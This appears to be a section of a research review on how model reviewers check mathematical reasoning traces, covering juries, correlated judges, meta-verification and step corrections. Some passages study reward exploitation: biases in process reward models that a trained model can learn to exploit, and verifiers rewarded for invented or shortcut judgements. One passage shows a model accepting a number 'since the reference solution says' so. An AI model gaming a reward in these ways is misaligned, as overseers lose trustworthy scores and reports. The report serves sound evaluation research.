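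### Stronger workers make less visible mistakes

The worker's ability also affects what the reviewer catches. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had each of 15 models, from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to GPT-4o, review solutions from all 15. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each worker attempted each problem 64 times, and the reviewers judged a sample of eight attempts, half of them right and half wrong where possible. To compare workers fairly, the team measured the detection of wrong answers only on problems that every worker had got wrong at least once.

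In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak worker, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Nearly all the reviewers showed this pattern in all three subjects. Weak workers often contradicted themselves or made other surface-level errors. Strong workers tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. When a separate model classified the errors, surface-level ones were also rarer among better workers.

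Most of these models are now old, but the newer ones in *Hard2Verify* behaved similarly. All three reviewers tested for this caught errors most easily when they came from Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three workers. If developers validate a reviewer on an old worker's traces and then upgrade the worker, there will be fewer mistakes in total, but the unchanged reviewer may miss a larger share of them.

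Reviewers raise more false alarms on hard problems, rejecting solutions that are correct. Zhou and colleagues found that reviewers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so a reviewer whose own solution was wrong rejected a correct one. On problems classed as hard, 39.1% of the false alarms contained such a mistake. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), cites false-alarm rates from this work of 49.0% in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. On problems of medium difficulty, reviewers' accuracy rose steadily with their own ability to solve problems, but on hard mathematics it levelled off at around 65%.

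These false-alarm figures are probably too high. Zhou and colleagues judged each solution by its final answer, so they marked a reviewer wrong when it rejected a solution that had a bad step but a correct answer. In ProcessBench, about half of the solutions with correct answers in the hardest olympiad set contained a wrong step. Some of the "false alarms" on hard problems may therefore be real errors.

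### Edits that change the score and not the reasoning

A reviewer can also react to features of a trace that are unrelated to its correctness. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, edited 4,687 solutions to mathematics problems, about half of which contained a planted mistake. They added steps that only restated earlier ones, reordered steps that did not depend on each other, or inserted phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition". None of these edits should affect a score that measures correctness.

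The five process reward models tested had different weak points. Padding raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by more than 10% on 47.6% of the solutions. Math-Shepherd-7B was more sensitive to order. Reordering raised its score by more than 10% on 32.8% of solutions, and the correlation between its scores and correctness fell from 0.38 to about 0.23. Confidence phrases had little effect on that correlation in any of the models.

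For padding, part of the explanation is arithmetic. Many systems score a trace by averaging its step scores. If a trace has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, and someone adds $m$ steps with an average of $\bar r_{\text{new}}$, the trace's score changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r\right),$$

assuming that the scores of the original steps stay the same. Suppose the four steps of the multiples trace score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, an average of 0.70. Repeating the count of multiples of 4 twice, at 0.95 each time, raises the average to 0.78, although step 3 is as wrong as before. A developer who used the lowest step score would still get 0.2.

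Llama-3-8B, a small general model prompted to judge correctness in words, was much less affected by all three edits, and its correlation with correctness never fell by more than 0.014. That correlation was only 0.34 to begin with, so the model was a more stable reviewer but not necessarily a better one. The reordering result also needs some caution, because people who checked a sample of 500 edited solutions found that 11.3% of the reordered ones no longer made sense. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid solutions they identified, but some may remain among those nobody checked. Even small biases matter when a score is used as a training reward, because a model can learn to exploit them.

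### Flags on traces with the right answer

Most real data has no step labels, so developers have only the reviewer's flags and perhaps an answer key. Wang and colleagues studied how a reviewer's flags relate to whether the final answer is correct. The worker, Nemotron 3 Super, attempted each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems 64 times, with 80% accuracy. A jury of four other open models reviewed the traces and agreed on a list of defects. The jury reported an average of 0.99 defects per trace with a right answer and 4.86 per trace with a wrong one. For defects it rated fatal, the averages were 0.17 and 2.31.

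The jury found at least one defect that it rated as real in 372 of the 384 wrong-answer traces and in 505 of the 1,536 right-answer traces. The other 12 wrong-answer traces are clear misses, because something must have gone wrong in them.

The 505 isn't a reliable count of right answers reached by flawed reasoning, because no person checked whether the flagged steps were wrong. Some are surely false alarms. Others are harmless, because the jury also listed mistakes that the worker had noticed and corrected. The higher count for wrong answers is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a reviewer can solve the problem, a different answer is enough to show that the trace contains a mistake, and the reviewer can keep searching until it finds a step to flag. That step need not be the one that caused the failure. Of the 3,384 defects, 254 were only reports that the solution was cut off or incomplete,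 which required hardly any checking of the reasoning.

The figures support using the flags to choose which traces to check again. But discarding every flagged trace would have removed a third of the right answers along with nearly all the wrong ones, whereas checking answers against the key could have removed the wrong ones without losing any right ones.

### Does a model review its own work worse?

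Having a model review its own reasoning is convenient, but it may repeat its own misunderstandings. He et al. compared how well three models found errors in their own traces and in those of other models. All three did worse on their own traces, with the largest gap for DeepSeek-R1, which scored 36% lower.

Comparing how a model reviews its own work with how it reviews other models' work also changes the traces being reviewed. DeepSeek-R1's errors might be hard for any reviewer to see, as the results on strong workers suggest, but that can't explain all three gaps. If only the difficulty of the traces mattered, the model with the most obvious mistakes should have done better on its own work than on the others'. Models therefore seem likely to have some weakness in reviewing their own work, though all the scores were low and the models tested are from 2024 and early 2025.

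Results for the newer models in *Hard2Verify* are less uniform. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in any other model's. GPT-5 also had its lowest detection rate on Gemini's solutions, so at least some of Gemini's trouble came from those errors being hard to catch. GPT-5 had no special difficulty with its own mistakes. The risk in self-review appears to depend on the model, and the safest way to measure it is to give the same traces to the model that wrote them and to an outside reviewer. According to Zhou and colleagues, concurrent work by Lu and colleagues found reviewers from a different model family particularly effective.

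Workers also check themselves while they write, with remarks such as "wait, let me check that". In DeltaBench, about 68% of these reflections did not lead to the right answer. The traces were selected because they probably contained errors, so the figure would be lower in a normal sample.

### Errors in the human labels

All of the benchmark scores are calculated as if the human labels were correct. Gupta and Joshi, citing an earlier DeepSeek paper, report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, the set OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, are wrong. Hard2Verify's labels are probably more accurate, because every one went through three rounds of review. For DeltaBench, He and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' judgement may have introduced subjective bias.

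Even a low rate of labeling errors limits what a score can show. If 10% of the "right" labels and 10% of the "wrong" labels were mistaken, a perfect reviewer would score 90, and a reviewer that made the same mistakes as the annotators would score higher. Differences of a few points near the top of the table could reflect agreement with the annotators' mistakes as much as skill.

Annotators' mistakes are also unlikely to be random. Park and colleagues showed their planted errors to 800 online workers, who caught 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the inventions but only 39.4% of the omissions. Confident wording made the workers less likely to report an error. These were casual readers who saw one item each, so trained mathematicians with an official solution should do much better. But if annotators tend to overlook missing premises, they will label some incomplete steps as correct, and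 the benchmark will count a false alarm against a reviewer that notices the gap.

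## Using several reviewers, and reviewing the review

A single reviewer misses many wrong steps but is usually right about the ones it flags. A developer can therefore catch more errors by pooling the findings of several reviewers, as long as they don't all miss the same steps. The pooled list also contains every reviewer's false alarms, so a person or another model has to check it.

### How Reasoning Jury reaches a verdict

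In Reasoning Jury, the Amazon system, each reviewer (or juror) first lists the defects in the trace without seeing the other jurors' lists, so one juror's confident mistake cannot sway the rest. The system then combines the lists by consolidation or by deliberation.

In consolidation, one more model reviews the whole trace with the jurors' findings attached. Under its prompt, the model must treat these findings as unverified leads and reread each cited step before adopting a finding. It must also merge duplicates and add any defect the jurors missed. It must not treat the number of jurors behind a finding as evidence for it.

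In deliberation, the jurors debate under a moderator model, which picks the next speaker and might ask it to defend or withdraw a particular claim. The juror rereads the trace and then argues, concedes or raises a new defect. The moderator sees only the jurors' findings and their conversation, never the problem or the trace, because a moderator with its own opinion about the defects could silence jurors who disagreed. Wang and colleagues did not test whether this precaution helps. The debate ends when a full round brings no new argument, when everyone agrees, or when the jurors start repeating themselves. A defect goes into the verdict if a majority endorsed it, or if one juror raised it and nobody objected.

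Majority vote and union are simpler ways to combine the lists. Suppose three jurors review the trace about multiples of 4 and 6. One flags only step 3, where the worker wrote "multiples of 24". Another flags only step 4, where the wrong total appears. The third flags only step 2, wrongly objecting to the 16 multiples of 6. Under a majority vote, no step has two votes, so the trace passes. A union flags all three steps, including step 2, which is correct. A good consolidation or debate would keep the objections to steps 3 and 4 and drop the one to step 2.

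### What pooling gains

The clearest test used three copies of one cheap model, gpt-oss-120b, which differed only through random sampling. Their results on Hard2Verify were as follows.

| Method | Balanced F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 67.3 to 69.3 | 52.3 to 55.3 | 84.6 to 86.6 |
| Majority vote | 67.4 | 52.4 | 87.2 |
| Union of findings | 80.2 | 74.1 | 80.8 |
| Deliberation | 82.3 | 78.6 | 80.8 |

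The gain came from recall, while precision fell slightly. At July 2026 list prices, deliberation on all 200 solutions cost $12.35, about 16% of the $79.13 for a single pass by Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 73.7. The jury used 7.6 times as many tokens, but each output token cost about a fortieth as much. Consolidation cost $6.50 and scored 80.3. GPT-5.4, the best single reviewer, scored 83.9, slightly more than the jury. Deliberation is also slow because the jurors respond in turn. This delay is acceptable when sorting a training set, but it is harder to accommodate in reinforcement learning, where training has to wait for the reward.

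Majority voting did badly because it counts only exact agreement on a step. The published rates imply that, of the 780 wrong steps, all three copies caught about 270, two caught 140, only one caught 170, and none caught 200. About 69% of the flags raised by only one copy were correct, compared with 87% of those raised by at least two. Agreement is some evidence that a flag is right, but a majority vote here misses about 170 real errors to avoid about 80 false alarms. With five different small and medium-sized open models, the vote caught only 38.2% of the wrong steps, fewer than the best of the five caught alone.

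The union gave most of the benefit without any discussion. Deliberation had a higher balanced F1 than the union in four of the six juries that Wang and colleagues tested and a lower one in the other two, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. On DeltaBench, the union scored 61.7 and deliberation 61.5. Consolidation or debate mainly helps by producing a single list without duplicates or contradictions, although nobody has measured whether the explanations on that list are more accurate.

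The quality of the models mattered more than their variety. Two juries of five different open models scored 80.2 and 80.8 with deliberation, no better than the three copies of gpt-oss-120b. Three copies of the weaker Qwen3.6-27B reached only 72.5. Adding four other models to GPT-5.4 raised its score from 83.9 to 84.4, too little to distinguish from chance. The choice of model for the final step also matters, especially in consolidation, where it changed two juries' scores by more than 6 points.

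A union becomes less useful as its members become stricter. If three reviewers each independently reject 10% of sound traces, their union rejects 27%. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes this problem in small models. A collection of prompts tuned to find errors caught the vast majority of them but rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Finding a combination of prompts that would also accept correct proofs required a second search.

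### Reviewers share mistakes

If the three copies of gpt-oss-120b made their mistakes independently, all three would miss the same wrong step about 10% of the time. This actually happened 26% of the time. Some errors are hard to see, and copies of one model have the same weaknesses.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far nine models from seven families share mistakes. The main task was natural language inference, in which each model, acting as a judge, reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The majority choice of 100 people counted as the correct label. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391 across all pairs, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means both judges always fail on the same items.

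A formula from survey statistics turns this average, $\bar{\rho}$, into a number of effective votes for a panel of $k$ judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\rho}}.$$

It comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $k$ independent judges has variance $\sigma^2/k$. Correlation multiplies this by $1+(k-1)\bar{\rho}$, so the average is only as steady as one taken over fewer independent judges. For Kohli's panel,

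$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} \approx 2.18.$$

As $k$ grows, the result approaches $1/\bar{\rho}$, here about 2.6, so adding more judges with the same average correlation would never give the equivalent of three independent ones.

Unanimity was therefore weak evidence that a verdict was right. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main set, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of inference problems and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, the best judge beat the panel. Some of the shared errors may be sensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were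 equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also had judges choose between pairs of responses. Their main panel had ten judges, using five open-weight models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel was worth about 3.5 effective votes. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were 91% to 93% accurate on RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were worth only 1.4 effective votes.

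Strong and weak judges shared fewer mistakes. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models. More independence does not always make up for worse judges. The average correlation can also mislead, because when a small group of judges shares a weakness, it can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

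These findings are compatible with the jury results because the tasks differ. In these two studies, each judge gives one label per item, so the panel votes and a lone dissenter is outvoted. A reviewer of a trace can add a specific finding to a list for others to check. The recall figures for the three gpt-oss-120b copies imply a correlation of about 0.47 between the wrong steps they caught, or roughly 1.5 effective votes, but pooling their findings still raised recall from about 54% to 74%. Several correlated reviewers can therefore recover many missed errors, but their shared approval of a step is weak evidence that it is right.

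### Another copy or another model?

The gpt-oss-120b result shows that a second copy of the same model can help, but a different model might help more. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and plant five errors in each. Two reviews by Opus, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the 4.1-point difference was not statistically significant. Much of the gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer of this material.

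The experiment was small, and its scoring may have favoured GPT-5.4 because a program matched the reviews to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, and many of Claude's reviews were in English. Only about 30% of the findings matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real defects. A repeated review in the same conversation scored significantly lower than a single review in a fresh session.

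Averaging scores has the same problem as voting. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, averaged different judges' scores to pick the best of eight proofs. This generally worked no better than using the best judge alone.

### Teaching a verifier not to invent faults

Pooling leaves the problem of separating real faults from invented ones. At DeepSeek, Shao and colleagues trained a model to do this as part of DeepSeekMath-V2. They began with an ordinary verifier and a set of proofs that mathematicians had scored. A complete proof received 1, a mostly sound one with small errors or gaps 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. If the expert's score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the score reward is

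$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof with an expert score of 0 earns half the reward. It earns nothing if it doesn't use the required format.

Like StepWiser's reward, this one depends only on the verdict. Suppose an expert gives the multiples trace a 0. A verifier that also gives it a 0 earns the full reward, even if it misses the real fault and its only complaint is an invented one, that there are 17 multiples of 6.

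A verifier can earn rewards without following the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that rejected every proof if the problem contained the word "triangle", and accepted other proofs only if they contained a row of three dashes. On a public set of proofs with human labels, the rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because language models often got geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, used dashes to separate sections. When the researchers trained a judge on labels from the same source, it got better at grading proofs, but the solutions it accepted were no more likely to have the right final answer. They suspect it had mainly learned to recognise poor style, such as missing justifications.

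Shao and colleagues' solution was to review the review, which they call meta-verification. Mathematicians graded the verifier's written analyses, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those grades. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and checks whether each reported fault exists. If none does, the analysis gets 0. If only some do, or if the faults are real but the score does not fit them, it gets 0.5. An analysis with no such problems gets 1. This grade became another factor in the verifier's reward:

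$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

The verifier that complained about the 16 multiples of 6 now earns $1 \times 1 \times 0 = 0$, although its score was right.

With this reward, the average quality of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But both quality figures come from the meta-verifier's grades, which were also the training reward. The verifier may have learned to report real faults, to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, or both. Grades from mathematicians or an unrelated model would be better evidence.

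The meta-verifier is also instructed to accept any analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors, so it catches a verifier's false alarms but not its false acceptances. In training, the expert's score partly makes up for this, because a verifier that passes a proof with an expert score of 0 gets no reward. But if a proof has three fatal errors, a verifier that reports only one of them can still get full marks.

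*AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing and checking advanced proofs, uses a stricter second check. Its meta-verifier compares each of the verifier's analyses with expert annotations and records whether the verifier found the first fatal error and whether it raised false alarms. This catches errors the verifier missed, but only on proofs that an expert has already annotated.

### Labelling proofs without an expert

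As the worker improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples with reliable scores. Shao and colleagues first showed mathematicians several analyses of each proof to speed up their work. They then automated the process with the following rule:

1. The verifier writes $n$ separate analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, a model writes $m$ checks. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of the checks confirm its findings.
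3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault survives the checks in any analysis, the proof gets a 1.
5. Otherwise, the developer discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

For illustration, let $n = 8$, $m = 5$ and $k = 2$. Suppose five of the eight analyses give a flawed proof a 1, and the other three report a fatal error and give it a 0. A majority vote would pass the proof. Under the rule, the proof gets a 0 if the checks confirm at least two of the three critical analyses. If they confirm only one, the proof goes to an expert or is dropped from the set. If they confirm none, it gets a 1.

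The rule thus lets a minority of reviewers overturn the majority, but only if the fault they report is confirmed on inspection. It still uses majority votes, but only to decide whether a reported fault is real, a narrower question than whether the whole proof is right.

Repeated analysis helps most with errors that the verifier sometimes catches. If each attempt has a 20% chance of finding a fault, eight independent attempts have an 83% chance of finding it at least once. But all the attempts come from the same model, so if it never recognises a certain kind of gap, a larger $n$ makes no difference. Checking the reported faults doesn't help either, because this one was never reported. The flawed proof gets a 1, and the next verifier trains on that label. This is a realistic danger, since the repeated reviews that Park and colleagues ran kept missing many of the same omissions.

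Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no error rate. Their competition results offer some indirect support. Mathematicians judged that the system fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and each fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 of the system's own checks. These results show that good proofs can pass, but they don't measure how often bad proofs pass.

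### What people still do

DeepSeek's system still depended on people after this rule replaced manual labelling. Mathematicians had scored the first proofs and graded the first analyses, so both models learned the mathematicians' standards. Mathematicians also graded the final competition proofs. In a similar process, experts can judge the cases that the rule cannot decide and check samples of its labels. Experts can also be wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimated accuracy of 90.4% for the human labels in the public proof set.

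An expert can work faster with a reported fault than with the trace alone, because the report shows where to look and what to test. To check the complaint about step 3 of the multiples example, a person only needs to notice that 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6. Someone without the complaint has to check every step and consider whether the worker left anything out. Shao and colleagues also found that models needed fewer examples to learn to check faults than to find them.

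Experiments with people give this idea some support. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), Wen, Lou and colleagues gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions in five subjects. In school mathematics, participants answered 66% correctly on their own. Those who compared two other people's solutions reached 83%, and those who also had two critiques of the solutions reached 91%. Each stage took about 15 minutes per question.

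Some of that improvement came from having more people's work to draw on. When Wen and colleagues gave each method the same total effort, a vote among separate answers reached 82%, and a vote among first-level critiques reached 87%. In the other four subjects, judging critiques beat the vote among critiques by less than 3 points or not at all. The participants were choosing an answer rather than deciding whether a particular fault existed, so the experiment is only a partial test of the claim.

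People could also use a model's critiques. On harder mathematics questions, participants scored 44% alone and 70% when they judged critiques by Qwen2.5-72B, whose own critiques reached the right answer 62% of the time. The models that Wen and colleagues tested gained little from reviewing critiques. On questions it found difficult, Qwen2.5-14B almost never reached the right answer after reading two wrong solutions. These models are small and old, but a checker that tends to accept what it reads would be a poor judge of another model's findings.

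Like the DeepSeek meta-verifier, a person who reads only the reported faults won't find the errors that the reviewers missed. To estimate how many there are, an expert also has to read a random sample of the traces that passed. If the expert finds no errors in 300 of them, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the traces that passed are flawed, assuming the expert missed nothing. Reading a trace that passed takes much longer than checking a reported fault, because the expert has no suspected error to start from.

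## How the reviewer corrects a step, and what it should be shown

A reviewer can also try to fix an error it reports, but the fix only helps if it changes the step that contains the error. *SuperCorrect* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small model reviews its own solution to an algebra problem. Step 4 simplifies a fraction incorrectly, and step 7 gives the answer as 5/2. The model approves step 4 and rewrites step 7, which changes the answer to 1/5. A larger model finds the mistake in step 4, explains it and gets the correct answer, 27/10. When SuperCorrect collects such corrections for training, only the larger model is given a known solution, so the larger model's advantage comes partly from that information and partly from its ability.

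### How much of the work the reviewer does

In the multiples example, the worker wrote in step 3 that numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 are multiples of 24. A reviewer could respond in several ways.

| Form | What the reviewer writes | What the worker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Location only | "Step 3 is wrong." | Find the mistake and count again |
| Hint | "Is 12 divisible by both 4 and 6?" | Work out the right rule and count again |
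| Replaced step | "Numbers divisible by both are multiples of 12, so there are 8." | Subtract 8 from 41 |
| Full rewrite | All four steps, ending in 33 | Nothing |

Wang and colleagues wrote two prompts that return a problem to a worker with the jury's findings. One lists only the numbers of the flagged steps, and the other adds the jury's explanations. Those explanations sometimes include the corrected value, so the worker may receive part of the solution along with the criticism.

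*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) describes SPLICE, a system that adjusts how much help the reviewer gives. The worker is Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, and the main reviewer is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a human-written reference solution. When the reviewer rejects an attempt, it cuts the trace after the last useful paragraph and adds a hint at one of five levels. At the lowest level, the hint only names the next goal, such as "count the numbers that are in both lists". At the highest, the reviewer carries out the one step the worker is stuck on, which makes it a replaced step. The level goes up when an attempt makes no progress and down when it does.

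The worker often ignored these hints. In early runs it either stopped reasoning at once or dismissed the hint with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively" and returned to its earlier approach. The researchers had a model rewrite each hint in the worker's style, and for the first 200 tokens after it they blocked the worker from using such words or ending its reasoning. Even so, the worker never finished 370 of the 2,500 problems. Of the 2,130 traces that passed, 1,362 contained hints, and 238 had received hints at the highest level without making verified progress. The researchers removed some obviously damaged traces and trained a small model on the rest. It solved 64.4% of AIME problems, against 60.6% for one trained on the worker's unaided traces. When they also removed the traces that had received highest-level hints without verified progress, the score was almost unchanged, but the model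 finished more of its proofs without getting stuck in repetition.

A hint can also give away too much. *MENTOR* (2026) limits each hint to one or two sentences with no formulas, calculations or final answer. It then uses a critique prompt to find hints that leak the answer or are too vague to name a concept. Both checks matter because the easiest way to avoid leaking the answer is to write a hint too vague to be useful.

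### Replacing one step

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, tested the replaced step in most detail. (InT stands for intervention training, and an intervention is what this report calls a correction.) The worker was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, and in the main experiment the same model was the reviewer. It received the problem, a reference solution and its own failed trace, with these instructions:

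1. Compare every step of the trace with the reference solution and record whether it is right.
2. Find the first critical error, meaning a false statement or invalid inference that spoils the line of reasoning and that the worker does not correct later.
3. Write one new step, in the worker's voice, that sketches the way forward without giving the exact answer.
4. Check whether the new step contains the answer, omits a key insight or comes too late in the trace, and revise it if so.

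The worker then continued from the prefix and the new step. It saw neither the reference solution nor the reviewer's analysis.

The method depends on it being easier to compare a trace with a reference solution than to solve the problem. A reviewer that would never have thought of 12 can still notice that the reference solution counts multiples of 12 where the trace counts multiples of 24. Under the second instruction, the target differs slightly from the first error as defined earlier, because a mistake that the worker noticed and fixed stays in the prefix.

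For the main test, the team chose 334 competition problems that the worker had failed in all 128 attempts, then let it continue from different starting points.

| Starting point | Correct runs | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.0984% | 40 |
| Prefix and the original wrong step | 0.0713% | 29 |
| Prefix only, stopping just before the error | 0.0726% | 31 |
| Prefix and a correction written without the reference solution | 0.171% | 47 |
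| Prefix and a correction written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |
| The same, with a larger reviewer (Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct) | 2.87% | 101 |

On very hard problems, the worker succeeded about 22 times as often with the correction as when it continued from its error, but more than 98% of the continuations still ended in a wrong answer. The team judged success by the final answer, so some of the successful continuations may contain bad steps.

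The exact percentages should be read with caution because they don't match the reported number of runs. The paper reports 32 runs per problem, or 10,688 in total. Solving 29 problems would take at least 29 correct runs, which is 0.27% of that total, but the table gives 0.0713%. Either there were more runs or the two columns come from different samples. The large difference between the rows with and without a reference solution appears in both columns, so it doesn't depend on this mismatch.

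Removing the error was not enough to help. The worker solved 31 problems when it restarted just before the error, against 40 when it started again from scratch. Restarting just before the error did help in an earlier experiment, where Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed a different small worker on 235 problems. That worker solved 98 from scratch, 120 from just before the error and 145 with a correction. Gemini may have located the errors more accurately, but the problems were also easier for that worker, so the two experiments do not show how much an accurate location helps.

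The reference solution made the biggest difference for a reviewer of the same size. Without it, the reviewer's corrections led to only seven more solved problems than starting over. This makes sense because the reviewer was the same model that had failed each problem 128 times. The test does not show whether the reviewer more often chose the wrong step or wrote a poor replacement.

The reviewer's ability to follow instructions also mattered. Qwen3-4B, a version of the model built more for reasoning, wrote corrections with a higher success rate (2.65%) but for fewer problems (73). It often started solving the problem itself halfway through the comparison, or left out the tags that a program needed to find the correction.

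The team also compared corrections with hints, which were passages from the first third of the reference solution. On 176 problems, the worker solved 11 with a hint, 18 with a correction and 25 with both. The comparison is biased towards corrections, because the team had picked problems on which 16 attempts with a hint had already failed. Still, the results suggest that using both can help more than using either alone.

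For the final training set, the same method produced a correction that led to at least one successful continuation on 1,076 of 4,048 problems. On the rest, the worker did not reach the answer even after the reviewer had seen the solution and rewritten a step.

### What a leak check can miss

One published correction shows how a reviewer can reveal the answer without stating it. The problem is to find the smallest possible number of different blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms in an infinite sequence of integers that never settles into a repeating pattern. The correction suggests the Fibonacci word, a sequence of two symbols, and adds that it has exactly $k+1$ different blocks of length $k$. Setting $k = 2025$ gives the answer, 2,026. The self-check passed the correction because the number 2,026 does not appear in it.

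The worker would still have to show that no sequence does better, but checking only the final answer does not test whether it has done so. So some of the measured gain could come from such leaks, although one example is not enough to tell how much.

The same correction contains a new mistake, the statement that every block of the Fibonacci word "appears exactly once in a certain pattern". In fact, every block keeps recurring forever. A worker could still reach the right answer from the suggestion, but the false remark would then be part of a trace that had passed every check, and a student model would learn to write it.

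### Rewriting the whole trace

InT also had the same model rewrite its entire failed solution with the reference in view, and compared training on these rewrites with training on single corrections. Both models then went through the same reinforcement learning. The model trained on rewrites scored 15.5% on a set of olympiad problems, against 25.6% for the one trained on single corrections. On another benchmark, the model trained on rewrites scored slightly higher.

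One possible reason is that a rewrite replaces the worker's sound steps as well as its bad ones. InT's corrections were usually under 200 tokens, in traces that averaged nearly 7,000, so almost all of the text remained the worker's own. The worker also assigned a lower probability to the rewritten solutions than to the traces with a single correction, so training on the rewrites had to change its behavior more.

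Another problem with writing a full solution next to a reference is that the model can copy necessary results without deriving or checking them. In *Learning from Repaired Reasoning*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B the AIME 2024 problems with their worked solutions, and its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 99.2%. They then used another model to find responses that had copied a necessary result in this way. When they no longer counted these responses, accuracy fell to 75.8%, hardly better than without the reference. In one response to a counting problem, the model wrote a question about where the number 56 came from, then accepted the number "since the reference solution says this is the case".

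### Repairing in rounds

A trace can contain several unrelated errors, and a correction can introduce another, so some systems review the corrected trace again. *Audited Reasoning Refinement* (Bhattacharyya, Riazi and Rooshenas, 2025) uses this approach to grade database diagrams, which show what a database stores and how the parts relate. The researchers planted mistakes of 11 kinds in 450 training diagrams. The worker, a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, wrote its reasoning and feedback on each diagram. GPT-4o then reviewed both using a rubric for that database.

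In each round, GPT-4o deletes false claims of mistakes and adds explanations of mistakes that the worker missed. The system then calculates an F1 score by comparing the revised text with the known mistakes. The loop stops when the score changes by less than 0.05 in two consecutive rounds, or after five rounds. If the scores were 0.60, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.82, the loop would stop after the fourth round.

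This rule detects when the score has stopped changing, which doesn't mean the text is good. The published algorithm also returns the latest version rather than the best one, so with scores of 0.60, 0.80, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70, it would return a worse text than the one from round two. A second loop, which improves the style, has a stricter rule and keeps a new version only if the style score rises and the factual score has not dropped below its starting level.

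Training on the repaired reasoning and feedback raised the worker's average F1 on 150 diagrams of an unfamiliar hospital database from 59 to 76, compared with 74 for GPT-4o. A 7-billion-parameter version improved from 46 to 55. Training the larger model on feedback alone gave 65, so repairing the reasoning was probably worthwhile. But the experiment didn't test a single round, so we can't tell what the repetition added. GPT-4o, which made the repairs, also graded the test answers. However, experts who read feedback on 60 real student diagrams preferred the trained model's work, for example by 84 to 60 in F1 on how many items a relationship can link.

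Shen and colleagues measured each round of correction separately on mathematics. Their reviewer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sees the reference solution but must follow the worker's approach. It replaces the first wrong stage of the trace, and the worker continues without seeing the solution. If the answer is still wrong, the reviewer searches the new text for the next error. Of 100 failed traces by Qwen3-1.7B, 51 reached the right answer within one round, 85 within two and 95 within three.

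These rates are much higher than InT's, mainly because the tasks were easier. The worker had failed each problem only once, compared with 128 times in InT, and it had help from a much stronger reviewer. Some of the recoveries may also have come from trying again. In a separate test with a 4-billion-parameter model, 30% of the continuations from just before an error reached the right answer without any correction.

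More rounds also leave more of the reviewer's work in the trace. The reviewer never reopens an earlier repair, so a mistake in the first one stays in the trace. If the worker still gets the right answer, the final check will not reveal the mistake. In training, a limit of two rounds gave better results than a limit of three, although the third round rescued more traces. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model benefited from learning directly from reference solutions in the unsolved cases.

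### Writing towards a known answer

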